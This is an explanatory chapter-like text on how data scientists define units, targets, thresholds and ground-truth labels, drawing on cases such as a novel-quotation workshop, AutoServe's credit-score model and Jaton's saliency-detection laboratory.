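The test also fails some novels that contain no errors. When a speech runs over several paragraphs, printers usually put an opening quotation mark at the start of each paragraph and a closing mark only at the end of the last. The total can therefore be odd in a correctly printed book, although Passi and Jackson agree with the students that it should be even.

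### Dirty data

The novels were full of errors and inconsistencies, but Passi and Jackson argue that the same is true of most of the data that analysts work with. They call clean, complete and consistent datasets a "theoretical fantasy".

The vertical bars and the false quotation mark were errors, because the file should match the printed page. The dashes that marked speech were not errors, and the script would fail even on a perfect copy of a novel that uses them. Kasica, Berret and Munzner (2023) interviewed 36 data journalists for *Dirty Data in the Newsroom* and came to treat dirty data as a mismatch between a dataset and the mental model of the person using it. This definition covers both cases. A novel with no quotation marks can be clean for somebody who wants to read it but dirty for somebody who wants to split it at quotation marks.

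Carroll and colleagues give further examples that cleaning could not fix. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) marks speech with phrases such as "said he" instead of quotation marks. In *The Age of Innocence*, Edith Wharton puts "not the thing" in quotation marks to show the narrator's irony, although no character says it. The existing test collections also differ in what the software should find. One covers dialogue, another all text in quotation marks, and a third includes speech that the narrator paraphrases. The dialogue collection leaves out the words of a talking parrot in *The Awakening*, which arguably count as dialogue.

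According to Carroll and colleagues, many researchers nevertheless treat extracting speech as basic data cleaning, and publish little or nothing about how they did it or how accurate it was. Thomer, Akmon and colleagues (2022) similarly say that people often overlook or play down data curation, the work of making a dataset fit for use.

### Beginners' mistakes

The students' inexperience explains the mistake better than dirty data does, even if, as Passi and Jackson reply, learning to avoid such mistakes is part of an analyst's training. Programmers often confuse cuts with pieces, and a test on one sentence would have exposed the error.

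Better tools were available too. One was BookNLP, a program for analysing fiction that its developers described in 2014. Durandard, Tran and colleagues explain in *Automatic Annotation of Direct Speech in Written French Narratives* (2023) that BookNLP works out which kind of quotation mark a book uses most, then extracts the text between those marks. The workshop script recognises only straight double marks, which four of the twelve novels in Carroll and colleagues' collection use.

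BookNLP often makes mistakes. Carroll and colleagues measured its performance with the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of extracted passages that really are speech) with recall (the share of the real speech that the program extracts) and reaches 100 when both are perfect. BookNLP averaged 88 on the dialogue collection and 77 on the new collection, whose passages they had chosen for their difficulty. It scored lower still, at 74, on an older collection of six complete novels that nobody had chosen for difficulty.

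Durandard and colleagues compared two ways of finding speech in French fiction, punctuation rules and a language model trained on examples. They assembled 86 chapters in which people had marked the speech word by word, and trained the model on some of them. On well-formatted chapters, the rules scored 90 and the model 96. On badly formatted ones, some of which had lost all their line breaks, the rules scored 47 and the model 93. A team with such a model would have avoided many of the workshop's problems, but somebody would first have had to mark the speech in enough chapters to train it.

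The students could also have checked a random sample by hand. They mostly read files whose counts looked wrong, so they had little chance of noticing a novel whose count looked right but whose labels were wrong. If ten people had each read one page from five randomly chosen novels, they would have covered 50 of the 131 and had a fair idea of how often the script failed. Kasica and colleagues report that professional journalists make similar spot checks after they transform a dataset.

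Even experienced practitioners can find these judgements difficult. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) gave invented records to 51 people, most of them in technical jobs such as data scientist, software developer or analyst. One pair of records described Li Wei, a human resources manager on $72,000, and Wei Li, a "people operations lead" on $71,000. Twenty-four participants judged them to be the same person. In another task, 29 participants flagged at least one valid record that was unusual only in its format, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals or an income without a dollar sign. The more senior participants differed more from the researchers' standard on most measures.

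AbdElazim and colleagues attribute these answers to cognitive bias, which seems harsh. They had asked people to flag anything incorrect or suspicious, and somebody who cleans data for a living has good reason to flag inconsistent formatting. They also built the two records to describe different people, but the job titles mean nearly the same thing, and a clerk could easily have entered one person's name in both orders. The sample is small and the records are artificial, but the near-even split still shows that people with technical experience can disagree about whether two rows are one item or two.

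Inexperience therefore explains the miscounting and probably the lack of a random check, but not the disagreement over what makes a novel Gothic or the need to decide how to handle dashes.

### How the unit changes the answer

A journalist told Kasica and colleagues about a table in which two rows looked like duplicates because they had the same name and address. The rows belonged to a father and son who lived together, so deleting one would have removed a person from the data. The one detail that would have distinguished them, the date of birth, was missing.

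Kasica and colleagues call this kind of work "identifying items". It came up often in their interviews but not in the 16 earlier studies of data scientists that they reviewed. They suspect that data scientists do it too and that researchers have under-reported it. Six of the 36 journalists had made their own identifiers, usually by combining details such as name, address and birth date, with no guarantee that the result was unique.

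Even when each person's identity is certain, the analyst can choose what to count as one item of data. Suppose a company wants to know which of two subscription plans loses more customers. Customers on the old plan have subscribed for ten months on average, and those on the new plan for two. The analyst could count customers or *customer-months*, where a customer-month is one customer subscribed for one month.

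| | Old plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 |
| Customer-months | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cancellations | 20 | 10 |
| Cancellations per customer | 20% | 10% |
| Cancellations per customer-month | 2% | 5% |

The old plan's cancellation rate is twice the new plan's when measured per customer, but the new plan's rate is more than twice the old plan's when measured per customer-month. The monthly comparison is usually fairer because the new plan's customers have had little time to leave. But if most people who cancel do so in their first few weeks, the monthly rate makes the new plan look worse than it is, and the company should compare cancellations during customers' first two months on each plan.

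The trained model scored 96 and 93 on the French chapters when Durandard and colleagues counted individual words. When they counted whole quotations, treating one as correct only if the model found exactly where it began and ended, the same output scored 76 on the well-formatted chapters and 26 on the others. One wrong word within a long speech hardly affects the word score, but it makes the whole speech count as wrong in the quotation score. The researchers suggest that imperfect extraction may be good enough for studying broad literary patterns, but that producing an audiobook needs nearly perfect quotations.

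Practitioners can choose what counts as one quotation. The workshop script counts one of St. Aubert's remarks in *Udolpho* as two pieces of speech because the narrator interrupts it. Durandard and colleagues also count an interrupted speech as separate sequences, and they count two characters' speeches as one sequence if no narration comes between them. Either procedure would give the wrong number to a researcher who wanted to know how often characters speak.

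The unit matters again when analysts set aside part of the data to test a model. Durandard and colleagues kept each chapter wholly in either the training data or the test data, but they sometimes split a novel's chapters, such as those of *Madame Bovary*, between the two. The model may therefore have learned something about the style of a novel it was later tested on, which could have raised the score of 96. The badly formatted chapters came from a separate collection that the researchers used only for testing. A company that divides its records by customer-month runs the same risk if some of a customer's months are in the training data and others are in the test data.

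### What working data scientists report

Interviews suggest that professionals still make these decisions after training. A 2019 study that Kasica and colleagues reviewed draws on interviews with 21 data science professionals and orders their approaches to data by how much they intervene. They may treat data as given, or as something they capture, curate, design or create. The workshop covered much of that range in six hours. The group took files that other people had digitised, had a curator select from them, and then tried to make a new dataset of speeches that nobody had recorded as speeches.

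Hopf, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Based Craft*, interviewed 65 data scientists in 25 organisations. They argue that data scientists differ from most other technical workers because they have to make their materials (the data) and tools as well as their products. When a client has no suitable dataset, data scientists look for sources and combine them. One who worked for publishers combined data from social networks, Amazon and bestseller lists. Data scientists also decide how to treat outliers and missing values, and which measurements to turn into features. Before any of this, they need to find out what the entries mean. One who worked for energy retailers said the answers were often in the client's internal processes, not the documentation.

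Both studies rely on what people say about their work. Hopf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe their interviewees' everyday practice. The interviewees also described storytelling and pitching as part of the job, so they may have made their work sound more creative than it was. After a first round of analysis, Hopf and colleagues reread the transcripts for signs of craft, which made them more likely to find it. The interviews are good evidence that professionals recognise these decisions, but the workshop gives a much clearer view of somebody making one.

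One data scientist interviewed was enthusiastic about AutoML, software that chooses a model's settings automatically. It could raise a model's performance from 97.1 to 97.2 per cent without tedious experiments. But the data scientist was more interested in a question the software left unresolved: "what do I put in AutoML?"

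## Deciding what to predict and where to divide the cases

Once an analyst has settled what each row of a table stands for, someone has to choose the *target variable*, the quantity or category the model should predict. The choice is easy for a spam filter, because people broadly agree on what spam is. It is harder for an employer who wants a program to find good employees. In an example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the employer counts people as good if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage, even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways. Punctuality is a *proxy* here, something measurable that the employer uses in place of what it wants to know, as sales figures were for demand in the bakery example.

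Passi and Barocas use the term *problem formulation* for turning a broad aim into something that a model can predict. They studied the car-loan project at AutoServe, the DeepNetwork subsidiary that sells loan enquiries to car dealers. The project's initial aim was to supply better enquiries, which the team eventually turned into predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500.

### From a good lead to a credit score

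AutoServe sold *leads*, records of people who wanted a car loan, with details such as name, address, mortgage and job. It specialised in people with short credit histories or low credit scores (roughly 300 to 600 on a scale that goes up to 850), and processed close to two million leads in 2017. Dealers bought leads because few had the money or technical skill to collect their own. Bart, the project manager, wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

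The staff first had to agree on what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they decided to count a lead as good if the dealer could finance the person's purchase. This was only a proxy for bringing in business, because somebody who qualifies for a loan may still buy a car elsewhere or not at all.

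Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so one might finance a person whom another would turn away. The data science team therefore planned to match each lead with the dealer most likely to finance it, based on dealers' past decisions. But few dealers told AutoServe which leads they had approved, and dealers had little to gain by doing so. The data scientists concluded that they could not do the matching and told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something else to predict.

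They chose credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. A dealer considering an application gets the applicant's exact score from a credit bureau, with the applicant's consent. AutoServe couldn't do this because, as Passi and Barocas explain, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act bars the company from obtaining the score without explicit consent, and people had no reason to give consent to a company that did not make lending decisions. AutoServe had to rely on scores that people had reported to a few of its business affiliates or that came with leads it bought from lending agencies. These scores were given as ranges, such as 476 to 525, and Passi and Jackson report that the company had them for only about 100,000 of about 1,000,000 leads.

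AutoServe's business analysts had found that adding the ranges to their data improved their predictions of who would get a loan. They had struggled to predict the ranges with traditional statistics and hoped machine learning could do it for the other 900,000 leads.

That plan assumed that the two groups of leads were alike. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) describe a healthcare project in which a similar assumption failed. The team wanted to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease among everyone who came to a general clinic. Its first model predicted test results well, but the only patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor. The data scientist could not solve this problem and dropped the project. AutoServe's leads with score ranges came from particular suppliers, so they may also have differed from the rest. Neither published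 account reports a comparison of the two groups.

### Dividing the scores at 500

The suppliers divided the scores at different points. One might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525, and another might put it in 451–500. Max, the data scientist on the project, couldn't use overlapping ranges as categories, so he began to reconcile them.

The business analysts then suggested a shortcut. Market analysis and what Passi and Jackson call "word-of-mouth business wisdom" indicated that people with scores above 500 were very likely to get a loan. With 500 as the *threshold*, the value at which the team divided the cases into groups, Max only had to predict whether each lead's score was above or below it. He didn't need to reconcile ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450, because both were below 500.

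The threshold treats a score of 505 like a score of 590, and a score of 495 like a score of 310. It also removes the differences between dealers. The matching plan depended on these differences, because a lead could be good for one dealer and bad for another, but a person's credit score is the same whichever dealer receives the lead.

Lenders have to choose thresholds even when the target seems obvious. A creditor that wants to predict who will default first has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Target Multiplicity*).

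Max still had trouble with the range 476–525, which has 500 in the middle. A supplier's range of 451–500 caused no trouble because nobody in it scored above 500, but a lead marked 476–525 could belong to either category. Max said there were too many of these leads, and he tried several ways to separate them.

### Which records to keep

Max had already wanted to change the data once, for a different reason. At a meeting on 31 May 2017, he said that more than 50,000 applicants for these loans earned over $5,000 a month. He could not see why anyone with that income would need one, suspected that the figures were noise, and wanted to fix them before doing anything else. Martin, the director of data science, told him that a person's current salary doesn't show whether they need such a loan, and added, "Don't fix anything, please!" Justin, the chief technology officer, said that the applicants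 might have built up debts or filed for bankruptcy.

The managers were probably right to stop him. For people with high incomes and bad credit, income is a misleading guide to creditworthiness. If Max had removed them, the model would have learned a closer link between income and credit score than exists. But the managers' argument explains only how such applicants could exist, not whether all 50,000 figures were correct. People had entered much of the data themselves on web forms, and somebody could have phoned a small random sample of the applicants to check.

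Max later deleted every lead in the 476–525 range, and then reported an accuracy of 76%. He admitted that the solution was imperfect but thought it was a good way forward. Deleting these leads was easier to justify than altering the salaries, because nobody knew which side of 500 these people were on, so Max had no correct answers for training or testing the model on them.

But AutoServe wanted to use the model on leads without a credit score. Nobody can tell which of those people have scores between 476 and 525, so nobody can remove them before the model classifies the leads. The test therefore left out many of the hardest cases the model would have to classify in use. These cases were also among the most important, because AutoServe wanted to find people just above the threshold.

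The deletion may also have changed the mix of suppliers. A supplier that used ranges such as 451–500 and 501–550 would have kept all its leads, including those close to 500, while one that used 476–525 would have lost every lead in that range.

### What the 76% measured

Passi and Jackson explain in a footnote that "accuracy" on this project meant the proportion of leads the model identified as above 500 that were actually above 500. This is usually called precision. But in their main text they describe the model as accurate for all but a quarter of the leads, and as better than a 50/50 chance. Neither description follows from that definition. Precision does not measure how many people the model wrongly placed below 500, and the comparison with 50/50 is only fair if half the leads were above 500.

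Neither account gives the share of the remaining leads that had scores above 500, so nobody can judge from the published figures whether the model's 76% precision was good. A program that flagged every lead would have a precision equal to that share. If the share was 50%, Max's model was a large improvement, but if it was 76%, the model did no better than flagging every lead.

A small calculation shows what the deletion could hide. Suppose that 30 of every 100 leads the model flags in use have scores between 476 and 525. The 30 is invented, because neither account reports the size of this group. Suppose also that the model is correct on about half of these 30, as it would be by guessing, and on about 76% of the other 70.

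(70 × 0.76) + (30 × 0.50) = 53.2 + 15 = 68.2

Precision falls from 76% to about 68%. It would be about 73% if only 10 of every 100 flagged leads had scores in the deleted range, and 63% if 50 did.

Dealers would see a different figure again, because they judge leads by whether they can finance the person and sell them a car. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they would finance 80% of people above 500 and 10% of people below it. Of 100 flagged leads, about 68 would be above 500 and 32 below, so dealers would finance about 55 from the first group and 3 from the second, for a total of 58. A team that reported 76% would be describing the last proxy in the chain rather than the share of leads that dealers could turn into sales.

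### Two accounts of how the project went

The two papers differ about what the model achieved, though both describe the move from matching leads with dealers to classifying leads at 500 and report that Max struggled with the 476–525 range.

| | 2018 paper | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Leads in the range 476–525 | Max tried several approaches, then deleted them all | Max tried many ways to separate them |
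| Best result | 76%, which a footnote defines as precision | Accuracy slightly better than a coin flip |
| Search for outside data | Not mentioned | Free data did not help, and the team did not buy any |
| Law on credit reports | Not mentioned | Explained |
| Last event | Max returns to work on the model | The project stops |

A reader could conclude from the 2018 paper alone that the team had a moderately successful model and mainly needed to persuade the business staff, who did not trust it enough for a trial. The 2019 paper, read alone, could suggest that the team never had a usable model. Neither paper mentions the other's result or says when Max obtained the one it reports, so the published record doesn't show how the two results fit together.

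The 2019 paper gives a fuller account of the attempts to rescue the project. Daniel, the data science team's project manager, found free tax data for each postal district, on such things as income and what owners could afford to pay for a house. Max reported that none of it improved the model. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but Max said he would have to buy it to know whether it helped. Martin suggested that he read the description online. Max read it and remained unconvinced. The team did not buy the data, and the project stopped two months later.

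Max blamed the data. Ray, the business analyst, thought the problem was too hard. People with good credit pay their bills and have a steady income, he said, but there are a thousand reasons for bad credit, including gambling, divorce and unstable work in the past. He thought a model could distinguish a credit score of 750 from one of 450, but almost everybody who came to AutoServe had a low score. This plausibly explains why the final version of the task was difficult, but it is less convincing as a reason why AutoServe couldn't supply better leads, because the matching plan had failed for lack of data on dealers' decisions.

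### How other teams change the target

Other projects also change their targets, as AutoServe did. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare in late 2023 and found several ways they adjust a target to fit the data they have. One is what the researchers call *swapping*, or replacing the target when the first choice doesn't work, and they cite the car-loan team as an example.

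One interviewee wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and started with heart disease. It was hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements already in the data. Some of the second model's inputs were kidney measurements close to the definition of the outcome, so it may have had little to predict. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said it would matter more in a clinic.

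Several of the fifteen had firm minimum standards for predictive performance but were more flexible about how well the target matched what they wanted to know. One would not continue with a project unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people are stricter about performance because they can express it in one number, whereas judging how well a target matches takes several kinds of evidence. If so, teams will tend to move towards targets that are easy to predict. AutoServe's team changed its target because it lacked data, not because another target was easier to predict, but it did stop the project because the predictions were poor.

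Adjusting a target can also work well. Another interviewee wanted to measure the work ethic of new university students, which no one had recorded. The interviewee predicted each student's school grades from their test scores, and took grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. While teaching a first-year class, the interviewee found that students who rated low on this measure were more willing to copy homework. The measure also closely matched which students stayed at university and graduated. These checks support the measure, although a student who was ill or had a job might also get lower grades than their test scores suggest.

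These are people's own accounts of their projects, and the researchers recruited those people through professional networks. The accounts show that changing the target is a familiar practice in other fields, but they don't show how often it goes wrong.

### Fairness and the choice of target

Passi and Barocas argue that a model's fairness often depends as much on the problem it addresses as on its properties once finished. In their main example, an employer wants to hire personable sales staff. Personability is hard to define and measure, so the employer decides to predict applicants' sales figures instead.

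They describe three ways in which such a choice can put a group at a disadvantage. The quality the employer chose may be less common in that group, even though another target would have served the business just as well. The employer may measure the quality less accurately for that group, as police forces do when they use arrests as a proxy for crime. Or the available data may predict it less accurately for that group, so the model makes more mistakes about its members.

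They then compare the two formulations of the loan project. The matching plan would have given most people some chance of a loan, because the company would have sent each lead to the dealer most likely to finance that person. It would also have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' earlier decisions. The threshold would have held back people scoring below 500, including some whom dealers might have financed, but it might have led dealers to consider people they would previously have passed over. Passi and Barocas conclude that neither is clearly fairer, because the answer depends on whether it matters more to give borrowers as many chances as possible or to reduce dealers' biases.

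The comparison shows that the same person would have fared differently under the two targets. The benefit of the threshold is more speculative, since it assumes that dealers would lend to people just because AutoServe had sent them. Passi and Barocas also found that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either version. Business needs and the cost and availability of data shaped the choice.

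Passi and Barocas argue against a common approach of assessing only the finished model. That approach has considerable merit. Decisions affect people whatever the intentions behind them, and outsiders can examine a model without reconstructing what a team said in its meetings. If the team chose a bad target, the harm should show up in the results.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The program predicted the cost of care, and hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients with the same needs because access to care was unequal. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help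 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers found this fault in a program already in use by comparing its scores with patients' health, which the program was not built to predict. Someone who had compared only predicted costs with actual costs could have found the predictions accurate for both groups and approved the program.

Checking one model also doesn't show how the results would differ with another target. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used an artificial dataset that closely resembles the hospital records. They trained separate models to predict total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic illnesses, and used each model to select the 3% of patients at highest risk. The share of Black patients in the selected group varied by more than 10 percentage points between the models. For most of the outcomes, the selected patients' share of the total varied by less than 5 points.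 A hospital could therefore have selected a noticeably different group of patients with little loss on the outcome it wanted to predict, but only if somebody had tried another target.

Tax audits provide a similar example on a larger scale. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimate that the US tax authority audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record their race. Among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes, they trace much of the disparity to a decision to prioritise overclaimed credits over other kinds of unpaid tax. If the authority targeted all underreported tax and audited the same number of claimants, it would audit fewer Black claimants and detect more noncompliance, but each audit would cost more.

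Sometimes people also object to the aim itself. Passi and Barocas quote a journalist's description of how some US universities use financial aid to attract students who can pay. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four awards of $5,000 for wealthier students, who each pay the remaining $15,000 a year. Over four years the university gains $240,000. A model that predicted how applicants respond to discounts could be equally accurate for rich and poor, and the poor student would still lose the scholarship. A check on who received the money would reveal this if somebody thought to compare applicants by income.

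Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, agrees that a model can satisfy the usual comparisons between groups and still predict the wrong quantity, but proposes a test that can expose some such faults in a finished model. The evaluator names one or more acceptable measures of what the organisation wants, and an outcome that the model must not be predicting, such as race. For each outcome separately, the test converts the model's scores into probabilities of that outcome and measures the errors. It then checks whether the errors are reliably larger for the forbidden outcome than for the acceptable ones.

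Coston tried this on law school records, with a model that used entrance test scores and undergraduate grades to predict first-year grades. The acceptable measures were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but not for race. Its predictions correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with first-year grades (0.22). The predictions of a second model, trained to conceal race, correlated less with race (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16), but it did not pass either.

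A model might not pass simply because the evaluator has too few records to detect a difference. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the result stays the same, revisiting how the problem was formulated.

Checks on finished models can therefore do more than a reader might conclude from Passi and Barocas's argument. Examining the target is still necessary, because the evaluator needs either a separate measure of what the organisation wanted or a specific suspicion about what the model is predicting instead. At AutoServe the separate measure would have been dealers' decisions, for which the company mostly lacked data. An auditor who had only Max's final dataset could have compared the model's errors for different groups of applicants, but could not have found out how many people with scores below 500 a dealer would have financed. The auditor also could not have found out that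 the team had deleted the leads with scores between 476 and 525, unless the team had recorded the deletion.

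## Making the labels that count as correct answers

AutoServe had coarse records of the credit scores it wanted to predict. For many other tasks, nobody has recorded the answers, so a team has to produce an answer for each item before it can train a model. *Ground truth* is the set of answers that people treat as correct when they train or test a model. The answer attached to one item is a *label*, and the people who attach labels are *annotators*.

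A model that learns from examples needs these answers. During training, the computer makes a prediction for each item, compares it with the label, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Practitioners then test the model on labelled items they held back from training, and the score measures how well its predictions match those labels. They usually create the training and test sets by splitting one batch of labelled items at random, so the same people labelled both sets under the same instructions.

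For this reason, the score cannot reveal an error that both sets share. Suppose annotators label emails for a spam filter and mark every newsletter as spam, although the recipients had asked for them. If one email in ten is a newsletter, a model that learns the annotators' habit perfectly scores 100% but is wrong about one email in ten. A model that classifies every email correctly, including the newsletters, scores only 90%. Random mistakes do lower the score. If tired annotators mislabel 5% of the test emails at random, a perfect model scores about 95%.

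### A laboratory makes its own answers

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) follows the making of a ground truth from the first meeting to the reviewers' decision. Jaton spent two years in a computer science laboratory at a European technical institute, and from November 2013 took part in a project run by two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. They were designing an algorithm for *saliency detection*, or finding the parts of an image that first attract a viewer's attention. Software that crops or compresses pictures could use it.

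People disagree about what is striking in a picture, and until 2007 the field had no ground truth for ordinary photographs. Jaton describes how Liu and colleagues then made one by narrowing the problem to finding the most striking object. From 130,099 images they picked 20,840 that seemed to contain only one such object. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each image, and the team kept the image if the rectangles shared more than 80% of their pixels. About 13,000 images passed, and the team discarded the others, more than a third of its selection, because the three people disagreed. Nine other people then marked 5,000 of the remaining images, and the team used the average of their rectangles as the correct answer.

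Other laboratories used this dataset to compare their algorithms, and in doing so accepted its definition of the problem. In 2008 Wang and Li pointed out that a rectangle includes some background, so an algorithm that traced an object's outline could score lower than a cruder one. They outlined the objects in 300 of the images by hand.

The group that Jaton joined had other complaints. The existing images were simple, with one or two objects and few faces, whereas people's own photographs are cluttered and faces attract attention. The answers were also all-or-nothing, but the group wanted an algorithm that could rate one face as more important than another. By December 2013 they had collected 800 images, mostly from Flickr, 632 of them with faces. They tried to vary the size and angle of the faces. One student suggested avoiding a basketball photograph, since annotators might mark a player's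 face just because they recognised it.

Thirty workers from a crowdsourcing company then drew rectangles around whatever caught their attention. The crowdsourcing cost about US$950. The group had considered asking for exact outlines, but one of the students expected the workers to either do "a very sloppy job" or take too long and cost too much. By February 2014 the group had tens of thousands of rectangles, which it turned into answers in four steps.

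1. They laid all the rectangles for an image on top of each other, which gave more weight to regions that more workers had marked.
2. They used a standard formula to choose a threshold for each image, and discarded the regions below it.
3. Within the remaining regions, they traced the outlines of objects and faces by hand, which took a week.
4. They gave each outlined object or face the average weight of its region.

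The student who had argued against outlines thought people would disagree about which things were striking but not about their edges. "You know where the tree ends," the student said. But a rectangle can contain several things, so in the third step the researchers also had to decide what the workers had meant to mark.

The group picked 250 images at random to design the algorithm and kept the other 550 to test it. On the test images, it clearly beat the published algorithms they compared it with. But a major conference rejected their paper in June 2014. All three reviewers objected that the group had tested the algorithm only on its own ground truth. One of the students told Jaton that most of the older datasets had no more than ten images with faces, so testing on them made no sense. Jaton adds that the algorithm would have lost on the older datasets to algorithms designed around them, and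 concludes that "to a certain extent we get the algorithms of our ground truths". A year later the group submitted the same dataset and algorithm to a smaller conference, presenting the dataset as the main contribution, and won the award for best short paper.

Jaton's claim that two algorithms built on different ground truths can't be ranked seems too strong. The reviewers had reason to be suspicious, because the group had chosen the images, defined the answers and then designed its algorithm to reproduce them, while its rivals had been built for another task. Scores on the old and new datasets, with separate figures for images with and without faces, would have shown where the new algorithm did better and where it did worse. Jaton predicts that it would have lost on the old datasets, but nobody ran the test. The case does show that when the group made the 800 answers, it decided what the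 algorithm had to do and what would count as doing it well.

### Keeping many sites in step

Three researchers could settle most of these questions in the laboratory's cafeteria. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) studied a much larger project, in which a company and several universities built a *benchmark*, a dataset with fixed tasks and scoring that lets teams compare their models. It consists of videos of daily activities, filmed by almost 1,000 people around the world with cameras on their heads. About 15 local groups recruited them. Engdahl followed the project online for 14 months, interviewed 15 computer scientists and other practitioners, and studied the project's recorded workshops, forum and documents.

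The project set a standard for each stage. Engdahl uses *alignment work* to mean the less visible explaining, negotiating and adjusting that made each standard effective in practice.

| Stage | Standard | Alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | A list based on a US government survey of domestic life | Staff asked volunteers about their routines, added activities such as rock climbing and limited the time spent on any one |
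| Recording | High-definition video from head-mounted cameras | Staff taught volunteers to film in online meetings, showed them examples and sometimes delivered the camera and waited outside in a car |
| Annotation | Short, literal sentences about visible actions | The project wrote detailed guidelines and had two annotators describe each five-minute clip |
| Scoring | Fixed tasks and measures of success | Organisers ran a contest on a shared platform, and corrected errors that outside scientists reported |

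A standard list of activities was not enough. The survey classified cooking breakfast as a household activity and not as childcare, and its categories did not always fit the lives of people far from the United States. One member of the project therefore asked volunteers what they normally did and suggested that they film the listed activities they already did. Sites also used different cameras, which the creators welcomed because a model trained on footage from only one kind of camera might come to depend on that camera's peculiarities.

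The annotators, who worked for two companies in the Global South, wrote roughly four million sentences, such as one describing how the camera wearer "removes the water bottle". The project estimated that this took almost 30 years of work. The guidelines told annotators to imagine describing the video to somebody who couldn't see it. The sentences left out what the person intended or felt, so the benchmark can test whether a model recognises that somebody picked up a knife, but not whether it recognises the reason.

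The dataset's creators describe the footage as unscripted and captured "in the wild". Engdahl disputes this because volunteers agreed beforehand what to film, learned how to keep their activities in view, and were told to keep tattoos out of the picture where possible. One volunteer mentioned "performance anxiety". Engdahl writes that daily life in the resulting dataset happens mainly in the kitchen and not in the toilet.

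The criticism of the phrase is fair, but secretly filming people in their homes would have been indefensible, and a volunteer's own kitchen is still closer to daily life than a studio is. For someone choosing a model, a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will handle activities that nobody agreed to film, or people who don't try to keep their hands in view. Engdahl did not measure how much worse models do in those cases.

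### When annotators disagree

Teams also differ in when they decide what a label means. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) found three patterns among teams that need experts to label their data. Guerdan and colleagues report that the study drew on interviews with fifteen data scientists, and they describe the patterns as follows. In principled design, the team writes its guidelines before labelling starts. In iterative design, it plans to revise them during labelling. In improvisational design, it works out the labels as it goes, without a fixed plan.

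According to *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, a later summary of the research, clients sometimes imposed requirements after a team had finished a complete set of labels. If a client then decides that a refund request counts as a complaint, many of the old labels become wrong even though no annotator made a mistake. Zajac (2022), who observed people designing a ground truth, warns that choices made before labelling often become invisible, so nobody can inspect them when a model later fails.

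When several annotators have labelled the same items, the team has to combine their answers into one label per item. Suppose a company wants a model to identify which customer messages are complaints. Two junior clerks and a senior clerk each label ten test messages, and the model then classifies them. The figures are invented.

| Messages | First clerk | Second clerk | Senior clerk | Majority | Model |
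|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | complaint | complaint | complaint | complaint | complaint |
| 3, 4 and 5 | other | other | other | other | other |
| 6 | other | other | other | other | complaint |
| 7 and 8 | complaint | complaint | other | complaint | complaint |
| 9 | other | other | complaint | other | other |
| 10 | complaint | other | other | other | other |

The model's measured accuracy depends on how the company handles the clerks' disagreements, even though its predictions stay the same. If the company takes a majority vote, the model is right on nine of the ten messages (90%). If the senior clerk overrides the others, the model is right on six (60%). If the company drops the four messages on which the clerks disagreed, the model is right on five of the remaining six (83%).

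The choice can also change which of two models scores higher. Against the majority-vote labels, the first model scores 90%, and a second model that always agrees with the senior clerk scores 70%. Against the senior clerk's labels, the first model scores 60% and the second scores 100%.

To choose between these scores, the company needs to know why the clerks disagreed. The senior clerk may know a legal definition of a complaint that the others haven't learned, or may have heard so much grumbling over the years that they no longer notice mild complaints. Dropping the disputed messages avoids the question but, like deleting the credit scores around 500 at AutoServe, removes hard cases from the test that the model will still have to classify in use.

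Majority vote is the easiest and most common method, according to *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021), but it doesn't always produce an answer. If two of four annotators choose red, one blue and one yellow, no label has more than half the votes. The team can then ask the annotators to reconsider, drop the item or pick one of their answers at random.

Published projects also use expert override. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) used two experts, one in biomedicine and one in computer science, who each labelled 200 abstracts. Their agreement was 0.788 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The team treated the biomedical expert's labels as correct, partly because that expert had played a major role in creating the labelling scheme. This was sensible, but it meant that a correct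 label was partly whatever one of the scheme's designers would choose. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) instead used five students, who labelled the same papers separately and discussed their disagreements every week. The project leader decided only when the students could not reach a consensus.

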